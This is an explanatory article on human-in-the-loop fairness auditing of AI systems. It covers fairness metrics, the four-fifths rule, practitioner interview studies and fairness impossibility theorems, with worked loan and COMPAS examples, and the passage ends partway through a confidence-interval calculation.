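# Human-in-the-Loop Fairness Auditing: How Practitioners and Stakeholders Identify Biased Model Behaviour

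## What is a fairness audit, and where do people enter it?

A fairness audit is a structured test of whether an AI system treats some groups or individuals worse than others. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. Because a system can do well on average while failing one group badly, auditors usually measure its performance separately for different groups and compare the results, a method called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for this with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about every case in A and wrong about every case in B has an overall accuracy of 90%, even though its accuracy for B is zero.

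Evaluations like this made AI fairness a public issue in the late 2010s. In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that courts there use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk at nearly double the rate for white defendants (summarised in *FairCompass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Researchers later found that five commercial speech-recognition systems made many more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers, and that a system for enrolling patients in a care programme gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health.

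Barocas and colleagues avoid calling these audits, because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed actors and responsibilities, and it covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. They consider a disaggregated evaluation at most one part of an audit. Liu and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a practitioner exploring a model's results with a visual tool. In their approach, which they describe as human-in-the-loop, the software calculates and displays results, while a person picks the groups to examine and the notion of fairness to apply.

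### The harms an audit can look for

An unfair system can harm people in different ways. Allocative harm is the unfair denial of a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Representational harm is stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group in a system's output, as when an image generator draws every nurse as a woman. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes three forms of this last harm. People may feel alienated by a system that fails to acknowledge who they are, have to put in extra effort to get the same result, or lose the benefit of the system altogether.

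These categories come from a longer list in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022), which also includes damage to relations between people and to society at large. Shelby and colleagues warn that real harms do not fit neatly into separate categories. For example, a speech recogniser that mishears one accent works less well for people who speak with it. If an employer uses the recogniser to score recorded interviews, the same fault can also keep them from being hired.

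Naming the harm still matters, because a vague label like "algorithmic bias" leaves an auditor without a clear idea of what to measure. *Back to the Communities* (2025), an evaluation of image generators, argues that such a label can also hide the consequences and the people who bear them. Barocas and colleagues state that their guidance covers gaps in performance but not stereotyping or erasure. Comparing a lender's approval rates, for example, won't show whether its chatbot insults people.

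### The people involved

AI experts normally choose the features to protect, then the metrics, then the thresholds that separate fair from unfair, according to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026). Many of these experts are practitioners, people whose job includes building, testing or governing AI systems.

Stakeholders are the wider set of people with an interest in how the system behaves. Domain experts, such as loan officers in a bank, have professional knowledge of the field where an organisation uses the system. Decision subjects are the people the system makes or informs decisions about. Ordinary users can become user auditors by deliberately testing a system for harmful behaviour. In participatory auditing, people without AI expertise take an active part beyond being consulted.

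Who runs the test affects what it can examine. A development team knows its own system and can examine the components separately. Outsiders such as journalists and academics usually see only inputs and outputs, and for some systems they cannot see the outputs either. But Barocas and colleagues note that outsiders' results may be more credible, and that outsiders sometimes have expertise the team lacks.

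Whoever runs the audit, people have to choose the harms to look for, the groups to compare, the metric and the threshold before software can report that a system passed or failed. They then have to judge which individual cases look wrong and decide what to do next.

### Choosing the groups

Most audits start from protected features. These are characteristics, such as sex or age, for which the law forbids certain kinds of discrimination. Auditors sometimes add features that the law does not strictly cover but that may be related to a protected one, such as being a foreign worker. According to Luo and colleagues, experts often limit the assessment to a single protected feature.

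In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by gender. Liu and colleagues report that error rates differed by up to 20 percentage points between men and women, and by up to 19 between lighter and darker faces. The gap was larger when the data was split by both gender and skin tone, with accuracy as low as 65% for darker-skinned women and close to 100% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own dataset for this comparison because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one standard test set and 4.4% in another.

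Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. Race and gender are social categories, and official records may contradict how people describe themselves. Skin tone is easier to observe, but results about skin tone may not hold for race. Guessing membership from appearance can lead to mistakes and gives people a label they didn't choose. Some may not want the evaluation to happen, since a dataset that records group membership can itself do harm. Barocas and colleagues leave open who gets to make that decision.

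### Choosing the metric

A fairness metric is a formula that turns a notion of fair treatment into a number that auditors can compare across groups or individuals. Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 proposed metrics, with more than 20 in wide use. Five come up repeatedly.

For a lender, let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model approves an applicant and $Y=1$ mean that the applicant would repay. $G$ is the applicant's group, either $a$ or $b$. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

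**Demographic parity** holds when both groups have the same approval rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

Repayment does not appear in the formula, so an auditor can check it with nothing more than a list of decisions and group labels.

**Equal opportunity** holds when applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. That chance is the true positive rate.

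$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

**Equalized odds** is stricter. On top of equal true positive rates, it requires equal false positive rates, the share of applicants who would *not* repay but get a loan anyway:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

**Predictive parity**, or equal precision, starts from the approvals. It holds when the same share of approved applicants in each group would repay:

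$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a)=P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$$

**Counterfactual fairness** concerns individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group. With $X$ for the applicant's other features, and $\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow b}$ for the decision the model would have made had the applicant been in group $b$:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x, G=a)=P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow b}=1 \mid X=x, G=a)$$

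The simple way to test this is to change the group label in an application, keep everything else the same and run the model again, which is how Luo and colleagues define the metric. A fuller test would also change other entries that group membership may have shaped, such as income or years in work, and that requires a causal model.

Choosing a metric partly means choosing whose harm counts. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock at a workplace. A false positive lets in a stranger, which harms the employer, while a false negative locks out an employee. An audit that reports only one error rate will miss differences between groups in the other.

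### Setting the threshold, and the four-fifths rule

Two groups almost never score exactly the same, so an audit needs a fairness threshold, the largest gap on a metric that still counts as fair. The best-known one comes from US employment law. In 1978 several federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). Under the four-fifths rule in those guidelines, an enforcement agency divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one:

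$$\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}} < 0.8$$

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", but the rule has exceptions that require judgement. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool unusual.

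Computer scientists dropped most of this detail when they borrowed the 0.8 threshold. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how the rule became a "disparate impact metric" in research papers and then in popular fairness software. Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The borrowed version omits the rule's exceptions and compares each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate, which changes the result whenever a minority does best. In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Courts place more weight on tests of statistical significance, debate which population is the right comparison, and then consider whether the employer had a business reason for the practice.

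The rule's official standing is now in doubt too. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opposing view goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices and not simply at motives. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to finalize its rescission of the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Disparate-impact liability remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs and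 state agencies can still use it.

An auditor can still use 0.8 as a rule of thumb. The other common convention, which Luo and colleagues describe as widely accepted, allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points between groups. It can give a different answer from the ratio.

### One loan model, several verdicts

Suppose a lender tests a model on 200 applicants, 100 from each group. In group A, 60 would repay; the model approves 48 of them, along with 8 of the 40 who would not. In group B, 40 would repay; the model approves 28 of them, along with 6 of the 60 who would not.

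| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56 of 100 = 56% | 34 of 100 = 34% | 22 | 0.61 |
| True positive rate | 48 of 60 = 80% | 28 of 40 = 70% | 10 | 0.88 |
| False positive rate | 8 of 40 = 20% | 6 of 60 = 10% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 48 of 56 = 86% | 28 of 34 = 82% | 3 | 0.96 |

An auditor who picks demographic parity will fail this model under either threshold, while one who picks predictive parity will pass it under both. On equal opportunity, the model passes the ratio test comfortably, but its gap is exactly at the 10-point limit, so it fails if the auditor tightens the limit to 5 points. On equalized odds, it passes the 10-point test because both gaps are exactly 10 points, but it fails the ratio test because the ratio of the false positive rates is 0.50. Counterfactual fairness cannot be assessed from the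 table because it depends on what the model would do with altered applications.

The model is, however, slightly more accurate for group B. It makes the correct decision for 80 people in group A (48 approvals and 32 refusals) and 82 in group B (28 approvals and 54 refusals).

Even the way an auditor expresses a result can change the verdict. The model turns away 12 applicants in each group who would have repaid. It passes if the auditor compares true positive rates (80% and 70%, a ratio of 0.88) but fails if the auditor compares the shares of good applicants wrongly refused (20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67). Barocas and colleagues recommend thinking about this in advance, since small absolute gaps can be large relative ones. For example, error rates of 1% and 10% are only 9 percentage points apart, but people in the second group are ten times as likely to suffer the error.

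With samples this small, gaps can also arise by chance. A standard significance test on the approval rates gives a p-value of about 0.002, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For the true positive rates, the p-value is about 0.25, and the 10-point gap could easily vanish with another 200 applicants. Many audits are more useful for finding possible bias than for confirming it. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, because a confirmatory evaluation needs clearly stated hypotheses and must account for everything else that could affect performance.

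The metrics disagree partly because the groups in this example repay at different rates. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly the 60 people in A and the 40 in B who would repay. Its approval ratio would be 0.67, so it would fail the four-fifths test.

### Judging cases and deciding what to do

The table doesn't show why the model refused 12 good applicants in group B, so somebody has to read their files to find out. A loan officer might notice that most of the 12 had recently moved to the country and had short credit histories, and might think it wrong to hold that against them. Another officer might consider it a good reason for caution.

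Fairness researchers call the principle behind such comparisons individual fairness, which means that similar people should get similar outcomes. But Luo and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined, general method for measuring similarity between people, which helps explain why experts mostly compare groups instead.

Reviewers may also find that the records are wrong. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, although the loan example assumes that it knows. It has to estimate this or test the model only on past borrowers, whom someone had already approved. Other labels reflect the prejudice of whoever made them. Barocas and colleagues say that if there is no way to tell how inaccurate the labels are, the results of a disaggregated evaluation are meaningless, however careful its design. If a loan officer can overrule the model, testing the model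 alone leaves out part of the decision that applicants face.

Deciding what to do about a finding again takes judgement. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without refusing anyone it now approves, the lender in the example would have to approve 45 people in group B, 11 more than it does now. It could look for better information about the 12 good applicants it turned away, lower the bar for everyone in B and accept more defaults, or lower the bar for both groups, which would raise the number of approvals needed in B. It could also decide that equal opportunity was the right metric and change nothing. Watkins and colleagues write that in US fair lending, as of 2022, a bank defending its current model on grounds of business necessity had to switch if it found a less discriminatory one.

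Sometimes closing the gap is the wrong response. People may see face recognition as a threat however well it works, so making it equally accurate for everyone would not reassure them. The question then is whether to use the system at all.

Finally, auditors choose how much to disclose. ProPublica published its data, code and method, and other researchers used them to challenge and extend its conclusions about COMPAS. Development teams that test their own systems often disclose nothing, so people outside the company cannot know which metric the team picked or how large a gap it would accept.

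## How do practitioners check their own models for bias?

Companies publish little about their internal fairness tests, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who interview practitioners. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, carried out the first systematic study of this kind among commercial product teams. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 people across a wider range of products.

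Teams have often learned of a bias only when someone outside reported it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, cites Holstein and colleagues among the evidence that teams waited for such reports instead of looking for racial and gender gaps beforehand. In a 2019 study also included in the review, practitioners told Metcalf and colleagues that their employers had instructed them to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than search for harmful biases.

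Complaints are an unreliable way to detect bias because they come after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. A person who is refused a loan can't see how the lender treats other groups, and may never suspect a problem. The 2019 interviews may overstate how often teams learn of bias through complaints, because the researchers recruited partly by finding news stories about unfair products and contacting the teams responsible.

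Teams that did look for bias struggled to guess which groups to check. Published methods usually required each person's demographic details, but teams often had only coarser data. Developers of chatbots, search engines and tutoring software wanted ways to audit a whole system, since no single error rate describes a long exchange with a user. Most interviewees thought data collection was the best place to intervene, while researchers had mostly taken the data as given and tried to correct the model.

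### Trying the method on real teams

In 2021, Barocas and colleagues turned the design of a disaggregated evaluation into a series of questions for teams to work through. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, took those questions to 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies. The teams' products included text prediction, chatbots, fraud detection and software that picks out skills from résumés.

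The researchers first interviewed a manager from each of the ten teams for 30 to 60 minutes. They then led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops each, in which the team planned an evaluation of its own product. Six of the seven worked on language technology, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of AI. The researchers encouraged teams to keep planning during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none did.

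### Deciding what to test, and where

A team must decide whether to show that a gap exists or find out why it does. Barocas and colleagues point to the speech-recognition study in which Black and white speakers said the same words. A recogniser combines a model of sound with a model of which words tend to follow each other. Since the words were identical, the higher error rate for Black speakers almost certainly came from the model of sound.

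Testing one component alone can hide a problem in another. A face-identification system can only identify a face that a separate detector has already found. If a team tests it only on photos where the detector found a face, the results will leave out everyone whose face the detector missed.

The test setting also matters. To test a face-recognition lock, a team could run stored photos through the software or ask employees and strangers to try the door. The second test costs more, but it includes the real lighting and any guard who can override the lock. Developers can run either test before release, which outsiders can do only if the company gives them early access.

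### What counts as good performance?

Most teams in the workshops had no standard metric, but for some the choice was easy. Speech-to-text developers, for example, already measure the share of words a system gets wrong and can compare it between groups.

The text-prediction team usually judged its product by how often people accepted its suggestions. One member pointed out that usage doesn't measure success. If speakers of one dialect accept fewer suggestions, the suggestions may be worse for them, or they may prefer to type for themselves. The team had begun devising new metrics for the quality of the output and the severity of the worst failures. But four of the seven teams, including this one, struggled to agree on whether to use new metrics or keep the familiar ones.

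On the fraud-detection team, the argument was about whom the product should serve. Government fraud auditors wanted the strictest possible model. The companies running the money-transfer platforms wanted a looser one that would avoid flagging nearly every client. The team brought the two sides together and eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view", as one member put it. Another, referring to the platforms, said that "the customer defines what is the best metric".

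Nobody consulted the people whose honest payments the model might flag, though the platforms' preference for a looser model may have suited them, since it would flag fewer people. The negotiation had covered only overall performance, so when the workshop turned to fairness, the team could not choose a metric without going back to its stakeholders.

### Whose results to compare

Practitioners in the workshops wanted help from people who knew the affected groups. One said that experts, or people with experience of the harm, needed to take part in decisions about non-binary people and speakers of under-represented dialects. But teams mostly talked to customers and users, often only to get feedback on a product they had already built. Practitioners suggested drawing on their own team members' experiences and identities instead of outside advice. Madaio and colleagues warn that many AI teams are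 too alike for this to work well.

Every team named more groups than one evaluation could cover, and deciding which to test first caused the most debate. Practitioners suggested four rules of thumb.

Practitioners could start with the most severe harm. Some teams had no direct way to measure severity, so they would have to guess. One practitioner suggested multiplying the guess by the percentage of users in the affected group, which tends to favour large groups. Suppose a team scores a serious harm at 8 and a mild one at 1. If the serious harm affects a group that makes up 1% of users and the mild one affects a group that makes up 20%, the products are 8 and 20, so the mild harm comes first.

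Three of the seven teams discussed starting with whatever was easiest to measure or fix. One practitioner recalled that problems with British English had been quick to solve. But British English speakers are unlikely to be the people a text predictor serves worst.

Practitioners could ask which biases would look worst in a newspaper. For the text-prediction team, this question drew attention to speakers of African American English, whom one member ranked high for harm and medium or high for bad publicity. But the approach favours people who can make a complaint go viral, so publicity and harm won't always match.

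Finally, they could follow their company's market priorities. Almost every team's company released products in tiers, often beginning with English in North America. One product manager worried that if a tool made people more productive but reached speakers of a lower-tier language two years late, the gap between them and English speakers would grow.

A team with little time needs some way to choose, but a small, poor or little-known group can come last under most of these rules. The team may never meet anyone who would object.

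### Finding the data

To compare groups, a team needs enough examples from each group and a record of which group each example belongs to. Barocas and colleagues describe four ways to get this data.

Reusing an existing dataset is quick and cheap, but it may contain few people from the groups of interest. Collecting material from the web gives more control. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru took official photos of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them a rough balance of gender and skin tone. But the people in such photos have usually not agreed to take part, and someone still has to label the photos.

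Records of a system's use reflect the people it serves, but they often lack group labels. Recruiting people, paying them and asking how they identify is the most flexible option, but also by far the slowest and most expensive. It can place an extra burden on disadvantaged groups, and the collection method can exclude some people. In one project, many disabled people could not record and upload the samples that might have made systems work better for them.

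The number of recordings a team needs rises quickly as it adds groups. Three age bands, three gender categories and four dialects make 36 combinations, which require 3,600 recordings at 100 each. Testing every combination in both quiet and noisy rooms doubles that number.

A bias check can mislead if it ignores conditions such as lighting or the time between photos. When the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition, the software failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that differences in the time between the two photos might explain this. A team can hold a condition constant, for example by using only well-lit photos, but it will then miss any gap between groups that appears in poor light. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin.

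The teams that Madaio and colleagues studied fell far short of such careful designs. Privacy rules limited their access to demographic data, and one practitioner doubted that the company had any approved way to collect it. Several teams considered asking fellow employees to volunteer their data. One practitioner pointed out that this would yield data from "people who type like us". Another team noted that its own data would be mostly in English, although its product served speakers of many languages.

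### Paying for the work

These checks require time and money. Practitioners told Madaio and colleagues that managers would not fund an evaluation without evidence of harm, which the teams could not produce without the evaluation. Every team also felt pressure to expand into new places. One manager described being told to ship "more faster" and meeting resistance to anything that slowed the release.

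Many practitioners wanted their company to provide a standard list of groups to check and a central store of test data, so that teams wouldn't repeat each other's work. But Madaio and colleagues doubt that a company-wide list would reflect the needs of marginalised groups, because the same business priorities would shape it. They also suspect that some practitioners wanted someone else to be responsible for choosing the groups.

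### From occasional checks to regular pipelines

Practice appears to have become more organised since then. Deng and colleagues cover studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, safety and explainability as well as fairness. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Some did so because one colleague cared about fairness, and others found a bias by chance.

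Studies published since 2023 more often describe established in-house procedures. In one, developers said fairness testing had become a habit, especially where their employer supported it. While still defining the problem, some teams now look for bias in the training data and ask which groups a system might harm. User researchers share what they hear from the public, and some companies keep databases of the failures that users report and use them in regular checks.

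Deng and colleagues describe a 2025 interview study by Smith and colleagues in which many of the fairness specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines. These specialists had also found practical ways around organisational obstacles in their companies.

These studies interviewed different people in different years, so differences between the interviewees could explain part of the change. Vaast provides better evidence, having gone back in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this change in attitude does not show that anyone's tests improved.

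### What remains weak

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for this work. Some cannot tell equal opportunity from disparate impact. In one study, practitioners ran every metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. In another, they tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex. Without that column, a model can still use related information, such as job titles, and the team may be unable to compare results for men and women.

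A lack of organisational support is just as common a complaint, again in more than 120 studies. Companies give fairness work too few people and too little time, and start-ups struggle most because they are trying to survive. Regulation does not guarantee better practice. Researchers found organisations in finance, recruitment and healthcare that formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise to do it.

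More than 100 studies describe guidance and tools that don't fit the product being checked. A hospital's risk model, a music recommender and a chatbot can each be unfair in ways that one general checklist won't cover. For example, chatbot developers want to judge whole conversations, while standard fairness software mostly scores single classifications. Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where testing may look different.

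### How good is the evidence?

Most of this evidence comes from practitioners' descriptions of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Researchers observed and questioned people as they worked in only three studies, and ran controlled experiments in only two. Researchers can learn from an interview that a team has a testing pipeline, but not how many biases it catches.

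The participants are also mostly Western. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with participants from the United States, about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but on either figure it is the most represented country.

Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research co-wrote the 2019 interview study, the 2021 guidance, the 2022 workshop study and the 2026 review, so these four works are not independent of each other. Their position gives them unusual access to industry.

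### A less orderly picture

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), who are outside that group, found practitioners' checks much less systematic in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. They interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, including Pakistan, Ecuador, Sri Lanka and Algeria. They did not mention fairness in their recruitment messages, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it.

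Definitions of fairness varied widely. Twelve participants described it in terms of balanced or accurate data, ten in terms of how the model behaves, and four as an ethical duty, and some gave more than one answer. One participant had never heard the term. Another said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but high accuracy can hide total failure for one group, as the example of groups A and B showed. The interviewers explained fairness to participants who didn't know the concept, so some later answers may reflect more knowledge of it than those participants use in their everyday work.

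Only three of the 26 practitioners used explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and twelve did little or no evaluation, though these groups overlap slightly. Sixteen said they did not consider fairness when weighing performance, usability and deadlines.

One of the three, a data science manager working on North American projects, used several fairness metrics and broke down results by gender, age and region. Even this manager said that fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement.

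### Do the studies contradict each other?

The gap between these interviews and the specialists' pipelines is large. The two studies had very different participants, but both date from 2025, so the passage of time doesn't explain the gap.

| Study | Who took part | How they may differ from other developers | State of fairness testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues, 2019 | 35 interviewees at 10 major companies | Some worked on products that the press had called unfair | Often a reaction to outside reports |
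| Madaio and colleagues, 2022 | 33 practitioners at three technology companies | They volunteered for a study of fairness | Difficulty with metrics, groups and data |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | 21 senior practitioners | Many specialised in fairness | Dedicated pipelines, but too little time |
| Boufaied and colleagues, 2025 | 26 practitioners, projects in 23 countries | Recruitment messages did not mention fairness | Three used explicit fairness metrics |

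Boufaied and colleagues did not systematically record company size, which is the obvious explanation and fits the finding that start-ups get less support. They report that most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, which they call small or medium, but a team of that size can belong to a very large company.

Attention to fairness followed no clear geographic pattern among the study's 26 participants. One of the three who used fairness metrics was a researcher in India, and participants on several continents, including North America, neglected fairness. The sample is too small to compare countries.

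The participants' jobs probably matter more. Interviews with fairness specialists will naturally find companies that employ them. But some of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where a model may make no decisions about people. A developer on such a project may have no reason to calculate equal opportunity, and it would be unfair to count the project as a failure to test for bias.

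Both accounts can therefore be accurate. Some companies have built regular fairness tests, while many developers elsewhere have no agreed definition of fairness to test against. How common each situation is remains unknown, because none of these studies sampled companies at random. Even regular tests don't guarantee a thorough check. Smith and colleagues' participants also described unreasonable deadlines, which Deng and colleagues link to surface-level evaluations when practitioners could have done deeper analysis with more time.

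## Why do fairness metrics give conflicting or unreliable answers?

Fairness metrics can be misleading even when calculated correctly. Some conflict mathematically, so a model that passes one will almost certainly fail another. A gap between small groups may be due to chance. Faulty data can hide unfairness, and a reasonable model can look unfair even when the data is sound.

### Why both sides in the COMPAS dispute were right

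ProPublica found that COMPAS had unequal false positive rates across groups. Northpointe, its developer, pointed out that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of defendants labelled high risk in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are compatible, and that a tool satisfying predictive parity must have unequal error rates when one group reoffends more often than the other.

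In this setting, a positive prediction is a high-risk label. Take a group of $N$ defendants and let $p$ be its base rate, the share who reoffend. The tool flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the people who reoffend, so the number of true positives is

$$TP = TPR \times pN$$

Precision, written PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, or $TP/(TP+FP)$. Rearranging that gives the number of false positives:

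$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

The false positive rate is this number divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the first fraction differs between them. The table shows the case where both are 0.8 and the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
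|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A developer who wants equal false positive rates here has to let precision or the true positive rate differ between groups, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly and both false positive rates are therefore zero.

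In COMPAS data from a Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, partly because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

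The difference matters if a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. If judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone labelled high-risk in the table, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.4 extra months in one group and 0.6 in the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, meaning that in each group, 30% of the people given a score of 0.3 reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

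A short proof follows an argument in Smola and Smola (2026), *The Pokémon Theorem*. Let $m_1$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $m_0$ the average score of people who do not, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p_a = p_a m_1 + (1-p_a)m_0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_b = p_b m_1 + (1-p_b)m_0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

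$$p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(m_1 - m_0)$$

If the base rates differ, $m_1 - m_0$ must be 1. Scores range from 0 to 1, so everyone who reoffends must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge's estimates.

### How much room does the theorem leave?

These results concern exact equality, and auditors usually accept a small gap. In the earlier lending example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay. The lender could build a better model that approves 50 people in A, of whom 45 would repay, and 37 in B, of whom 32 would. The true positive rates would be 75% and 80%, the precisions 90% and 86%, and the false positive rates 12.5% and 8.3%. No gap exceeds 5 points, although the base rates are 20 points apart. The model would still fail the four-fifths rule, because B's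 approval rate of 37% is less than four-fifths of A's 50%.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases by computer, counting the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, in steps of one percentage point, that two groups could have within a set tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. At a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

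This result is limited because a combination of rates can be arithmetically possible even when no one can train a model that achieves it. Bell and colleagues also tested real datasets, but they used the known outcomes to search for fair selections of people, and a lender does not have those outcomes when it decides. The size of the base-rate gap did not by itself determine whether they found a fair selection. They found none for a Ukrainian school exam where the base rates for girls and boys differed by only 6 points, but they found some for a task about commuting times where the base rates for racial groups differed by up to 21 points.

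Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that as the tolerance for approximate fairness shrinks towards zero, the base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The two papers' results are consistent because 5 points is a generous tolerance.

Smola and Smola put a number on the trade-off between demographic parity, equalized odds and useful predictions. For a yes-or-no decision, in each group,

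$$|TPR - FPR| \le \frac{\text{gap in selection rates} + \text{larger gap in TPR or FPR}}{\text{gap in base rates}}$$

The left side measures how well the model separates people who would repay from people who would not. In the original loan example, it is 60 points in both groups (80 minus 20, and 70 minus 10). Because the base rates are 20 points apart, the two gaps on the right must add up to at least 12 points (60% of 20). They actually add up to 32, a 22-point gap in approval rates plus a 10-point gap in error rates, so less than half of the unfairness is mathematically unavoidable.

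The same paper includes a broader theorem that passing any finite list of fairness criteria never certifies a model as fair. Many criteria compare a quantity's average in two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some other quantity will have different averages, however many the auditor has already checked. This gives auditors good reason to distrust a "certified fair" label. But the theorem is a poor reason to stop measuring, because it treats every such difference as a violation, including ones that nobody would call unfair.

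Another way to resolve the conflict is to weigh how bad each kind of error is. If failing to flag a future reoffender is $c$ times as bad as flagging someone wrongly, the sensible rule is to flag anyone whose risk is above $1/(1+c)$. Chouldechova cites estimates of $c$ for criminal justice that range from 2.6 to more than 15. These put the cut-off at 28% for the low end and 6% for the high end, so whether someone with a risk between the two is flagged depends on the choice of $c$. Applying one cut-off to everyone will also usually leave the groups with different error rates.

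The impossibility theorems also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people adjust their behaviour to the decision rule, as borrowers might if they knew a good record would be rewarded. In this model, a designer can find a rule that gives both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups start out quite different. Whether real borrowers or defendants respond that way is an empirical question.

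### What can an audit learn from a small group?

The loan model approved 48 of the 60 good applicants in group A and 28 of the 40 in group B, a gap of 10 points in the true positive rate. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples, is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{60} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{40}} = 0.10 \pm 0.17$$

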